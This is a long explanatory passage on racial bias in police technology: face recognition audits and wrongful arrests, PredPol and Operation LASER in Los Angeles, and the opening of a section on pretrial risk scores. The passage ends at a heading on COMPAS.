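A police search compares one face with thousands or millions of others, unlike a phone, which unlocks by comparing one face with one stored face. A detective starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The program converts the face into a set of numbers, which should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two people. It then compares the probe with every picture in a gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. The gallery may contain arrest photographs, driving-licence pictures or images a company has copied from the internet.

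The operator can set a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, in which the program matches two different people, but more false negatives, in which it misses a picture of the right person. Searching a larger gallery of photographs also produces more false positives. If a program wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers, a search of 1,000 photographs will rarely return a false match, but a search of ten million will return about ten.

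An investigator can also search without a threshold. The program then ranks the gallery by similarity and a person reviews the top candidates, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in the slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The list always contains somebody, even if the culprit's picture is not in the gallery. The scores are also easy to misread, because each developer chooses its own scale and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

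An officer or analyst makes the final choice, but this is a weaker safeguard than one might expect. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a spring 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that programs tend to fail on pictures that people also find hard. People are worse at recognising faces of other races than their own, and in some studies, combining a person's judgement with a program's was less accurate than using the program alone.

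Searching a gallery of arrest photographs adds a separate racial gap in false matches, because a search can wrongly name only someone whose picture is on file. In a hypothetical city with 100,000 Black and 400,000 white residents, heavier policing of Black districts has left 50,000 people of each race in the arrest files. That is one in two Black residents but one in eight white residents. If the program is equally accurate for both races and police search for equal numbers of Black and white suspects, a Black resident is still four times as likely as a white one to be falsely matched.

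The gallery therefore reflects past policing, much as arrest records do in place-based crime prediction, and retraining the program does not change that. The police could delete the pictures of people who were never convicted. They could also balance the gallery by adding everyone's driving-licence picture, but that would spread the risk by making the whole adult population searchable.

### *Gender Shades* and the audits that followed

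The best-known finding of bias in this field concerned a different task, labelling faces as male or female. For *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use. The products mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Looking at sex and skin colour together revealed a larger gap than looking at either alone, as one would expect from Crenshaw's work on employment law.

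The companies responded quickly. Microsoft rebalanced its training data, and IBM announced a large public collection of face pictures with equal numbers across skin tones, sexes and ages. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered and whose error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that being named in public pushed the first three companies to improve, although a comparison of five companies cannot prove it.

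In December 2019 NIST published tests of 189 programs, this time on recognising people, and found that most performed differently across demographic groups. Privacy SOS, a website of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Massachusetts, quotes the main results. When the programs compared two photographs, they often produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Black and Asian people as for white people. When they searched a gallery of photographs for a match, the false positive rate was higher for Black women.

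Defenders of the technology replied that a large ratio between error rates can describe a tiny difference. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, gave the example of a program that missed true matches four times as often for Somalis as for Salvadorans, but still missed only 0.63% of them for Somalis. The arithmetic is right, but the example concerns false negatives, whereas false positives lead police to arrest the wrong person. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy cited the US border agency, which used travellers' citizenship as a stand-in for race and found that it made a "negligible" difference to accuracy. Those travellers looked into a good camera under controlled light, conditions that are missing when security cameras film thieves.

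### How far the gaps have closed

Programs have become much more accurate since then. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2020 and 2025 the lowest error rate fell by two-thirds for comparing two good photographs and by four-fifths for searching a gallery of mugshots. In a gallery of 1.6 million pictures, the best mugshot program in that comparison missed about one true match in 2,000 and gave a false match in about one search in 300.

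The racial gap in false positives has been harder to close. NIST's figures from March 2025 use country of birth as a stand-in for race. Among the ten most accurate programs, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times as high for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe. For the most accurate program, it was about 17 times as high. That program wrongly matched about one pair in 50 for West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

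These ratios are imperfect because estimates for small subgroups are noisy, mislabelled visa photographs can look like false matches, and cameras differ between countries. The chief scientist of one leading face recognition company told the Federation that the company's racial gap in practice was closer to a factor of 1.5. But NIST's tests use good photographs, and there is some evidence that gaps widen as pictures get worse.

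In NIST's gallery tests, updated in December 2025, differences in false alarm rates between demographic groups varied widely by product. One program gave false alarms about 19 times as often for West African women as for European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women. The number of photographs can't explain the first program's gap, since the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names underrepresentation in the training photographs as one possible cause.

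The Federation also followed several companies' products over time. Some companies greatly reduced the racial ratio within two or three years of their first test, while at others it stayed the same or grew even as overall accuracy improved. Developers can evidently narrow the gap, but it doesn't automatically narrow as overall accuracy improves.

A British case shows that police may turn down a fairer setting when they have one. In 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory reported tests of the software police use to search their national database of custody photographs. At one setting, it gave false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to *The Guardian*, police chiefs learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed this a month later, after forces complained that the share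 of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in testing. For more than a year, then, the police could have made searches less biased with their existing software, but they chose not to because it would have produced fewer leads.

### The case against being recognised

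Six months before *Gender Shades* appeared, Hassein (2017) asked in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* whose interests it would serve if machines could reliably identify Black people. Hassein, a programmer and organiser in Brooklyn who wants to abolish police and prisons, sympathised with Buolamwini, who had once had to wear a white mask before a program would detect her face. But Hassein expected the state to be the technology's most important user. Baltimore police had already used face recognition to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray died in police custody. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that half of American adults were in a face database available to law enforcement.

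Hassein made the plainest version of the inclusion claim, arguing that police would never use face recognition to hold officers accountable or to benefit Black people, so Black people had no reason to help make it work on them. Programmers could instead develop ways to fool it, and campaigners could demand a ban on police use. In the meantime, being hard to recognise might bring "some temporary advantages".

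Whether poor recognition gives Black people a temporary advantage depends on which mistakes a program makes. A false negative can hide someone from the police, but a false positive sends the police to someone who has done nothing. The Federation of American Scientists says that NIST finds fairly small demographic differences in false negatives and much larger ones in false positives. A program that is bad at recognizing Black faces therefore does little extra to hide Black people from the police and mostly mistakes them for one another. Even someone who shares Hassein's view of the police has good reason to want these errors fixed. This doesn't refute the rest of the argument, because the police can still use a corrected program for whatever purposes they have.

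In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) turned the point into a wider criticism of the technology industry. She took the responses of Microsoft and IBM to *Gender Shades* as typical. In such responses, a company admits that its product has harmed people, promises to do better and presents a more inclusive version as the remedy. Hoffmann thinks this rules out refusal, so that a demand not to build something becomes a request to build it better. The company gains good publicity and more data, and may avoid regulation. She calls this "discursive violence", meaning ways of talking that make other harms seem normal or acceptable.

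Including people in training data can also harm them. Hoffmann cites press reports that low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to diversify a set of training pictures. Even if the better product benefited the people photographed, they had not agreed to help make it.

Most of Hoffmann's evidence is company statements and advertisements. These show clearly how companies want to be seen, but not whether they persuade the public or regulators. She was still revising the article when events tested her argument.

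### Companies and cities that said no

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would give up face recognition. Amazon and Microsoft then said they would stop selling it to police. Hoffmann added a note saying the long-term effect of these announcements was unclear. Amazon had promised to stop for only a year, but in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely.

All three companies had done badly in the published audits. Two of them had first responded as Hoffmann describes, with talk of inclusion, but that did not prevent them from eventually refusing. The protests probably mattered more than the audits, since the audits had been out for more than a year. But because of the audits, the companies already had a public problem with race and face recognition when the protests began.

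Cities went further. San Francisco banned its agencies from using the technology in 2019, in an ordinance that cited racial injustice and continuous government monitoring. Boston followed in 2020. By April 2026, more than 20 American jurisdictions had banned police use altogether, according to the ACLU.

Many of the people who publicised errors wanted more than a correction. When NIST published its 2019 results, Jay Stanley of the ACLU said that inaccuracy was "only one concern" and that even accurate face recognition would allow surveillance on an unprecedented scale (Common Dreams, 2019). In a statement that appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*, Buolamwini called the study a "comprehensive rebuttal" of people who doubted algorithmic bias and also spoke of threats to civil rights. Both used evidence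 of bias to raise the question of whether police should have the tool. This is a serious problem for the view that studying bias distracts people from that question.

However, a campaign against face recognition that relies on its errors is vulnerable when error rates fall. In August 2026 the French-owned supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised first place in NIST's mugshot searches, including one with 12 million identities, and "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives. It told customers they could be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. The legitimation claim predicts this kind of publicity, but the advertisement does not show that any city dropped a ban because of it.

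Many suppliers also remained after the big companies withdrew. Clearview, which says it has collected more than 70 billion pictures of faces from the internet, is now among the most widely used by American law enforcement.

### Arrests of the wrong person

Known wrongful arrests are the clearest evidence of the harm that face recognition errors cause. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024), by the ACLU lawyer Wessler, counted at least seven in the United States. In April 2026, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, listed fourteen people by name, most of them Black. The total is at least fifteen, because the list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud in 2024 and who later showed that he had not been at the bank.

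Some of the increase comes from late discovery. Kimberlee Williams was added to the list in 2026 for an arrest in 2021. Other cases may never be discovered, because police often don't tell defendants about a search. According to the AI Incident Database, police in Miami ran about 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, and fewer than 7% of defendants learned that the technology had been used. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in five years. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the fifteen known cases without knowing how many of these arrests were mistaken.

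In these cases, police made arrests despite weak or conflicting evidence. In St. Louis, they searched with a grainy picture of a man whose hood partly hid his face. The program suggested Christopher Gatlin, and officers steered the victim, a security guard, towards picking him out. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the footage was not visibly pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

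Police are usually told to treat a match only as a lead and to look for other evidence, but the evidence they find next often depends on the match. The program picks out a person because they resemble the culprit. Police then put that person's picture in a line-up beside people who look less like the culprit, and the witness chooses the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such line-ups.

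In Kimberlee Williams's case, the match passed through so many people that most of them knew little about it. An investigator at a bank's headquarters sent a picture of a fraud suspect to an email list, and someone on the list ran it through an unnamed program and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had produced the match, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail and lost her job.

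These arrests all began with a false match, so more accurate programs would probably have prevented some of them. This is the best argument against refusing to correct the technology, and Hassein's essay does not answer it. A lower false positive rate for Black faces would especially help the people whom false matches have harmed most.

Better accuracy would not be enough, though. If the culprit is not in the photo gallery and the program returns a ranked list anyway, everyone on the list is innocent. A better program may even put a more convincing lookalike at the top. Several of the people wrongly arrested after a face recognition match are white, among them Kimberlee Williams and Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. Lipps spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home. A program with equal error rates across races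 would still produce cases like theirs.

Changes in police procedure address this more directly. In a settlement with Robert Williams, a Black man its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020, Detroit stopped letting officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into law, and Montana and Utah require a warrant for the face recognition search itself. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead and ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. Officers may still ignore such rules. Florence's police already had a policy against relying on a match alone, and the lawsuit alleges that the detective did so anyway.

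Errors aside, police use of face recognition may widen the racial gap in arrests. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson et al., 2022) compared American cities whose police used the technology with cities whose police did not. After adjustment for other differences between the cities, Black people's arrest rates were higher and white people's were lower where police used it. This is what the inclusion claim would predict, but the evidence is weak because the study covers arrests in general, most of which involve no face search, and departments that buy the software may also patrol differently. A study that followed departments before and after they adopted it, and recorded which arrests came from a face search, would be far more informative.

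Greater accuracy also helps some people. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and American investigators have used it to find victims of child trafficking. A missing Black child is worse off if the program fails on Black faces. As with Polaroid's film, the value of the improvement depends largely on whether the person in the picture, or the person's family, wants the match.

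### Immigration agents

The largest recent expansion of police face recognition in the United States has come from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). By July 2025, its agents were using face recognition built for the border on city streets, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). Their app, Mobile Fortify, lets an agent point a phone at someone and search several government databases. Agents used it in early 2026 during a large operation in Minnesota. The city of Minneapolis estimates that they made 4,000 arrests during the operation.

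In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, the advocates Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe how agents, who do not know a stranger's immigration status before scanning, also scan citizens, including protesters and neighbours. They argue that Black migrants face a double risk, because agents profile people by race and the software is less reliable on dark skin. Testing this claim would require a count of scans and their outcomes by race.

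More accurate face recognition helps some people and harms others. It protects a Black citizen whom the program would otherwise have confused with someone subject to deportation, but it also leads to the arrest of a migrant whom agents would otherwise have let go. Someone who thinks the deportation is lawful and right would count that arrest as a success, while Hassein would count it as the harm the essay warned about. Measuring error rates can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same figures.

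ICE agents took up the app while critics were still calling the technology unreliable, much as Baltimore's police had used face recognition before *Gender Shades*. The expansion therefore does not show that making the software fairer gave ICE its new power. Money, political will and access to government photographs seem to have mattered more. This weakens the idea that correcting bias enables surveillance, and it also means that leaving the bias in place is a poor way to prevent surveillance.

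ICE now plans to share the technology with local police. Documents describe an app for checking a person's immigration status, which could go to more than a thousand agencies, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026) puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some departments already had access by June 2026. ICE is also linking the data in its separate enforcement systems, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). This could make a face scan from one encounter easier to use in another.

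Local bans offer limited protection against this. In 2021, Minneapolis banned its police from using face recognition, but the ban did not apply to the federal agents who scanned people's faces there five years later.

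## Predictive policing in Los Angeles: a tool abandoned

From 2011 to 2020, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur within hours. Critics said that it sent officers back to Black and Latino districts because police had always gone there. The LAPD eventually abandoned the program, so the case is also evidence about what happens when police lose a contested tool instead of getting a fairer one.

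### How PredPol chose its squares

PredPol's developers, professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks. An earthquake temporarily raises the chance of more earthquakes nearby, and burglaries and car thefts follow a similar pattern. Statisticians call such processes self-exciting.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set out the method. The software divides a city into squares 150 metres across, about the size of a block. For each square it adds a background rate, based on the past year's recorded crimes, to a temporary increase from each recent crime there:

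expected rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes, of θωe^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary, the expected rate in that square rises from 0.05 to 0.07 crimes a day, and about half the increase is gone a week later. The program ranked all the squares and marked the top 20 in each police division for each 12-hour shift. Officers were supposed to spend their spare time in those squares.

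The program used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. The company said that leaving out race eliminated the possibility of civil rights violations, but location can be a proxy for race.

### When records follow patrols

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 crimes a month and residents report none of them. The police have ten patrol cars, and each car discovers five crimes a month wherever it goes. Six cars start in A and four in B, so police record 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. If the department then shares out its cars in proportion to recorded crime, A gets six cars again, and the department never learns that the districts are alike. If it instead moves one car each month to the district with more recorded crime, the gap grows:

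| Month | Cars in A | Cars in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Reports from the public can help. If residents of each district also report 20 crimes a month, the proportional rule gradually brings the split back to five cars each, but the other rule still sends every car to A.

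Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a version of this result. They imagined an urn in which red and black balls stand for crimes recorded in two districts. A ball is drawn at random, and an officer goes to the district its colour stands for. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. If the districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. Adding crimes that residents report weakens this effect but does not remove it.

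Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If officers spend 90% of their time in one district, the department should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In a simulation based on two Oakland districts, the correct split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the district with more drug use. The corrected model settled near that figure, whereas the original moved towards 100%. The proof assumes that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much occurs, and the researchers warn that the correction might fail otherwise. The correction also assumes that more crime should bring more police, which abolitionists dispute.

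PredPol could have adjusted its program to reduce racial disparities in patrols. A 2018 study led by one of its founders estimated that in Indianapolis the program would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the forecasts less accurate. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told the news site The Markup (2021) that it had not adopted the adjustment because this would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". His explanation assumed that patrols benefit residents, but critics consider them a burden.

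### Drug records in Oakland

Researchers can rarely compare police records with all the crime that happens. In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) avoided this problem by studying drug offences, because a national health survey asks people about drug use whether or not police have caught them. They applied the survey's results to a simulated population resembling that of Oakland, California, and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. But two areas with largely poor and non-white populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

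They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them. The forecasts for targeted squares then exceeded those for other squares by a growing margin.

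No officer acted on these forecasts, and the survey was national, so local drug use may have differed. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald's main objection was that PredPol did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because an independent measure of drug use existed, and that any model trained on uneven records would have the same problem. Some police departments did use PredPol to predict drug crime, against the company's advice. In Piscataway, New Jersey, it made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences, according to The Markup.

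### The Los Angeles experiment

The LAPD mainly wanted forecasts of burglary and car crime, which victims often report themselves. Those reports should weaken the feedback loop. A field trial also let researchers look for bias in real arrests.

The trial took place in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013 and covered 510 days. Each day, the program and a human crime analyst separately drew up maps of 20 squares. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know that there were two kinds. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on program days and analyst days. Among arrests of Black, Latino and white people across the three divisions, Black people made up 41.0% on analyst days and 40.6% on program days, and Latino people made up 45.2% and 46.0%. The differences were well within what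 chance could produce.

Arrests inside the marked squares nearly doubled, from 169 on days when analysts chose the squares to 326 on days when the program did. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because the program's squares also had about twice as much reported crime. On program days, arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Black people accounted for 82 of the 169 arrests in the analysts' squares (49%) and 182 of the 326 in the program's (56%). That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

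The trial's design may explain why it found no added bias. Officers worked in the same divisions on both kinds of day and followed the maps only in their spare time. The analysts also relied on past crime, so the trial compared two ways of using police records. It therefore tested whether the program was worse than the people it would replace, which is the question a defender would ask. Critics consider this the wrong question because they object to how police already patrol. Lum and Isaac had pointed out that human analysts often use the same data and have often produced unequal policing too.

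Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether arrests are themselves systematically biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches. The trial was also badly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Program days and analyst days alternated at random, so any crimes that officers discovered on one kind of day went into records that could later be used for both maps.

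Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version. Their ties to the company are a reason to want an independent repeat, though the randomisation would have made it hard to skew the result.

The evidence that the program reduced crime is weaker. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% on program days and 3.5% on analyst days, but these estimates were too imprecise to show that the program did better. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that a randomised trial of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

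### Millions of leaked predictions

In 2020 and 2021 reporters downloaded PredPol's forecasts from an unsecured website. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of them from 38 American cities and counties, and compared them with census data for neighbourhoods of about 600 to 3,000 people. In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted ones had a larger share of white residents. In one neighbourhood of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, PredPol predicted 12,187 assaults or vehicle burglaries over nearly two years. The company said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts and so received repeat predictions.

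MacDonald replied that the areas that received more patrols were those where residents had reported more crime. The analysis can't rule this out, because nobody has a full count of crimes to compare with the forecasts. But public reports are also skewed, because white and better-off victims are less likely to report crimes than Black, Latino and poor victims, according to The Markup. A program that uses only victims' reports could therefore still send too many patrols to poorer districts, even if every officer behaved fairly.

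The effect on people living in the squares is much less clear. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. This could mean the patrols were harmless, or that officers ignored the forecasts. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of the forecasts, though the records may be incomplete.

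Most police departments that replied to The Markup had already stopped using the software, and they complained mostly that it was not useful. Piscataway's police chief called it a "useless tool". A sergeant in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said his department did not need to pay for a system to know about shoplifting at a local shopping centre. Only one department, in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial pattern.

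### The case for dismantling

In *This is Not Minority Report*, a chapter in a collection edited by Ruha Benjamin, R. Joshua Scannell accepts the complaint about biased data but sees an obvious counterpoint, which is that somebody could account for the bias. A critic who objects only to bad data would then have little left to say against predictive policing.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition avoids this problem by objecting to policing itself. The coalition, which formed in 2011 and is based in Skid Row, a poor part of downtown Los Angeles, wants to abolish police surveillance and ultimately the police. Its co-founder Hamid Khan told Just Tech that a guiding principle was that surveillance is "not a moment in time, but a continuation of history". In its 2018 report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, the coalition says it does not seek more transparency or oversight, because it regards policing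 as violent by design.

That report drew on police documents, focus groups and a survey of 300 residents. According to The Intercept (2018), 76% of respondents said police never stopped them, while 2% reported being stopped at least 11 times a week. That 2% is about six people, so it is weak evidence about the whole city. The coalition described a "racist feedback loop" in which districts that were heavily policed in the past keep receiving a disproportionate share of police.

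Much of its evidence concerned Operation LASER, a separate LAPD programme that listed people it called "chronic offenders". Analysts gave people five points for things such as gang membership or being on parole, and one point for each recent "quality police contact". Officers could visit those with the highest scores or look for lawful reasons to stop them. A deputy chief, Dennis Kato, told The Intercept that people came off the list if police did not stop them. This is the same loop as in the patrol example, but with a person instead of a district. Police staff later said that only contacts involving a gun counted, but no written rule defined a "quality" contact.

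The coalition argues that audits help police keep a discredited method under a new name. In *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, it quotes 2019 emails in which the law professor Andrew Ferguson suggested that the LAPD give "predictive policing 2.0" more of a focus on police accountability. Ferguson also asked a maker of predictive software whether it had considered selling a product for that purpose, and said the product need not work differently, only be "pitched differently". The coalition also cites a reform advocate who told the LAPD that under his proposed approval process, "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected".

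These emails are unusually direct evidence for the legitimation claim because they show a reformer offering police a more acceptable description of the same kind of system. They do not show that this increased public approval of such systems. The coalition's later report, *Automating Banishment*, argues more broadly, linking data-driven policing to property development and the displacement of poor residents. If that is right, retraining a program would do little to change why police concentrate on certain areas.

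### An audit, and two programmes ended

*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, published by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General in March 2019, examined both programmes. LASER's rules varied widely between police areas. Of the eight areas that inspectors visited, two did not use the points system, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Of the listed people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime.

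The coalition says that nearly half of the people targeted through the list were Black. The inspector general, who counted only active entries, found that 31% were Black, close to the 34% Black share of arrests for serious violent crime. But Black people make up less than a tenth of the city's population, so the list looks heavily skewed unless arrests are a fair guide to violence.

Inspectors examined one month of tracking data for PredPol, which by then was limited to vehicle crime. Police cars made 24,247 visits to the program's squares in January 2019, and about 74% lasted less than a minute. The most-visited location, with 458 visits, contained a police facility. The department's two tracking systems also gave very different totals. In one area, one showed 3,877 hours of patrol in a year and the other showed 901. The inspectors could not tell whether PredPol had reduced crime. They recommended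 better records, written rules and independent evaluation, but did not tell the department to stop using PredPol.

The police chief, Michel Moore, went further in April 2019 and scrapped LASER's list of people. Police Magazine (2019) attributed this to the audit and to criticism from privacy groups. The audit thus helped bring about an outcome the coalition wanted, which counts against the view that audits mainly protect the programmes they examine. The coalition had itself made a request to the inspector general's office, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*.

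The LAPD dropped PredPol in April 2020. Chief Moore cited pandemic pressure on the budget, while the coalition credited its own campaign. Cost is a slightly odd explanation, since the inspector general's audit had found a year earlier that the department was getting the software free, though the company may have been about to charge for it. The campaign probably made a program of doubtful value easier to give up. Neither the audit nor Moore's explanation rested on a finding that PredPol was racially biased.

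### What replaced it

In the same month, the LAPD announced a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which it said would measure results and improve accountability. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". The coalition regards both as the old approach in new language. The new names support its prediction about rebranding, but they are weak evidence about whether officers patrolled differently.

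The business has continued under SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, which took over parts of Geolitica in 2023 and sells its own software for planning patrols. American police have had more trouble defending forecasts about individuals than forecasts about places. In Chicago, 85% of the people with the highest scores on a list of likely shooters and victims were Black men, according to a 2017 Chicago Sun-Times analysis, and the city retired the list in 2019. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on a list of people the sheriff's office expected to offend, at least one in ten of whom were children. The office admitted in a 2024 legal settlement that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

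British police use both methods. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025), based largely on freedom of information requests, found that at least 33 police forces had used crime prediction or profiling, 32 of them with tools that assess places and 11 with tools that assess individuals. Amnesty argued that the tools rely on records shaped by discriminatory policing, including stop and search, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces use data to put limited resources where people report the most crime, and that visible patrols there deter offending. This is essentially MacDonald's defence of PredPol. Amnesty's figures show that these tools are common, but the count includes everything from crime maps to personal risk scores and does not measure how much any one tool adds to racial gaps in stops or arrests.

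The British government has since expanded its plans. In August 2025 it announced funding for a crime map of England and Wales that would use AI to predict where offences will happen, and it wants the map working by 2030.

### Did policing in Los Angeles change?

Dropping PredPol probably changed little about street policing. The visits that inspectors counted in January 2019 totaled 1,293 hours, or about two hours a day for each of the LAPD's 21 areas, and some of that time was spent near police buildings. The department kept its crime records, analysts and patrol areas. If the program mostly sent officers where they would have gone anyway, as the trial and the leaked forecasts suggest, removing it would leave most of the racial gap in place. The cause claim predicts this, although the department removed the algorithm instead of correcting it.

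A proper test would compare stops and searches by race, before and after April 2020, in the squares PredPol had marked most often and in similar blocks elsewhere in the city. The pandemic and that summer's protests over George Floyd's murder would make the results hard to interpret, because both changed policing in the same period.

Ending LASER may have mattered more to the people on its list, although inspectors found that most of them had few or no recorded contacts with police under the programme, often because officers could not find them. Once the list ended, officers had one less reason to visit the rest at home.

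## Pretrial risk scores and the end of cash bail

After an arrest, an American court has to decide whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges often set cash bail, a sum the defendant must put up to leave. In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, gun and traffic charges, and a judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, as McKay (2025) recounts in *Who decides?* Even a few days in jail can cost someone a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

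Many courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters hope that judges will use it to release more people without a rise in crime. Critics object that a score built on arrest records brings the racial inequality in those records into judges' decisions, and some would rather end cash bail, or most pretrial detention, than improve the score. Kentucky told its judges how to act on the scores, and Illinois abolished cash bail, so there is evidence on both approaches.

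### How a score reaches a judge

From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky's tool was a list of twelve questions. A defendant got 7 points if the new charge came while another case was pending, 2 for lacking a verified local address of at least a year, 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Someone with all four had 13 points, the top of the moderate band. One more point, for having no verified means of support, moved that person into the high-risk band.

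A court officer then phoned the judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and gave the risk level but not the number of points. The judge decided within minutes, without seeing the defendant. None of the questions concerned race, but in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3, mainly because more Black defendants had missed court dates or had earlier felony or violent convictions.

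Judges also have a reason to be harsh that has nothing to do with the score. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can show that a person kept in jail would have caused no trouble if released.

### The dispute over COMPAS

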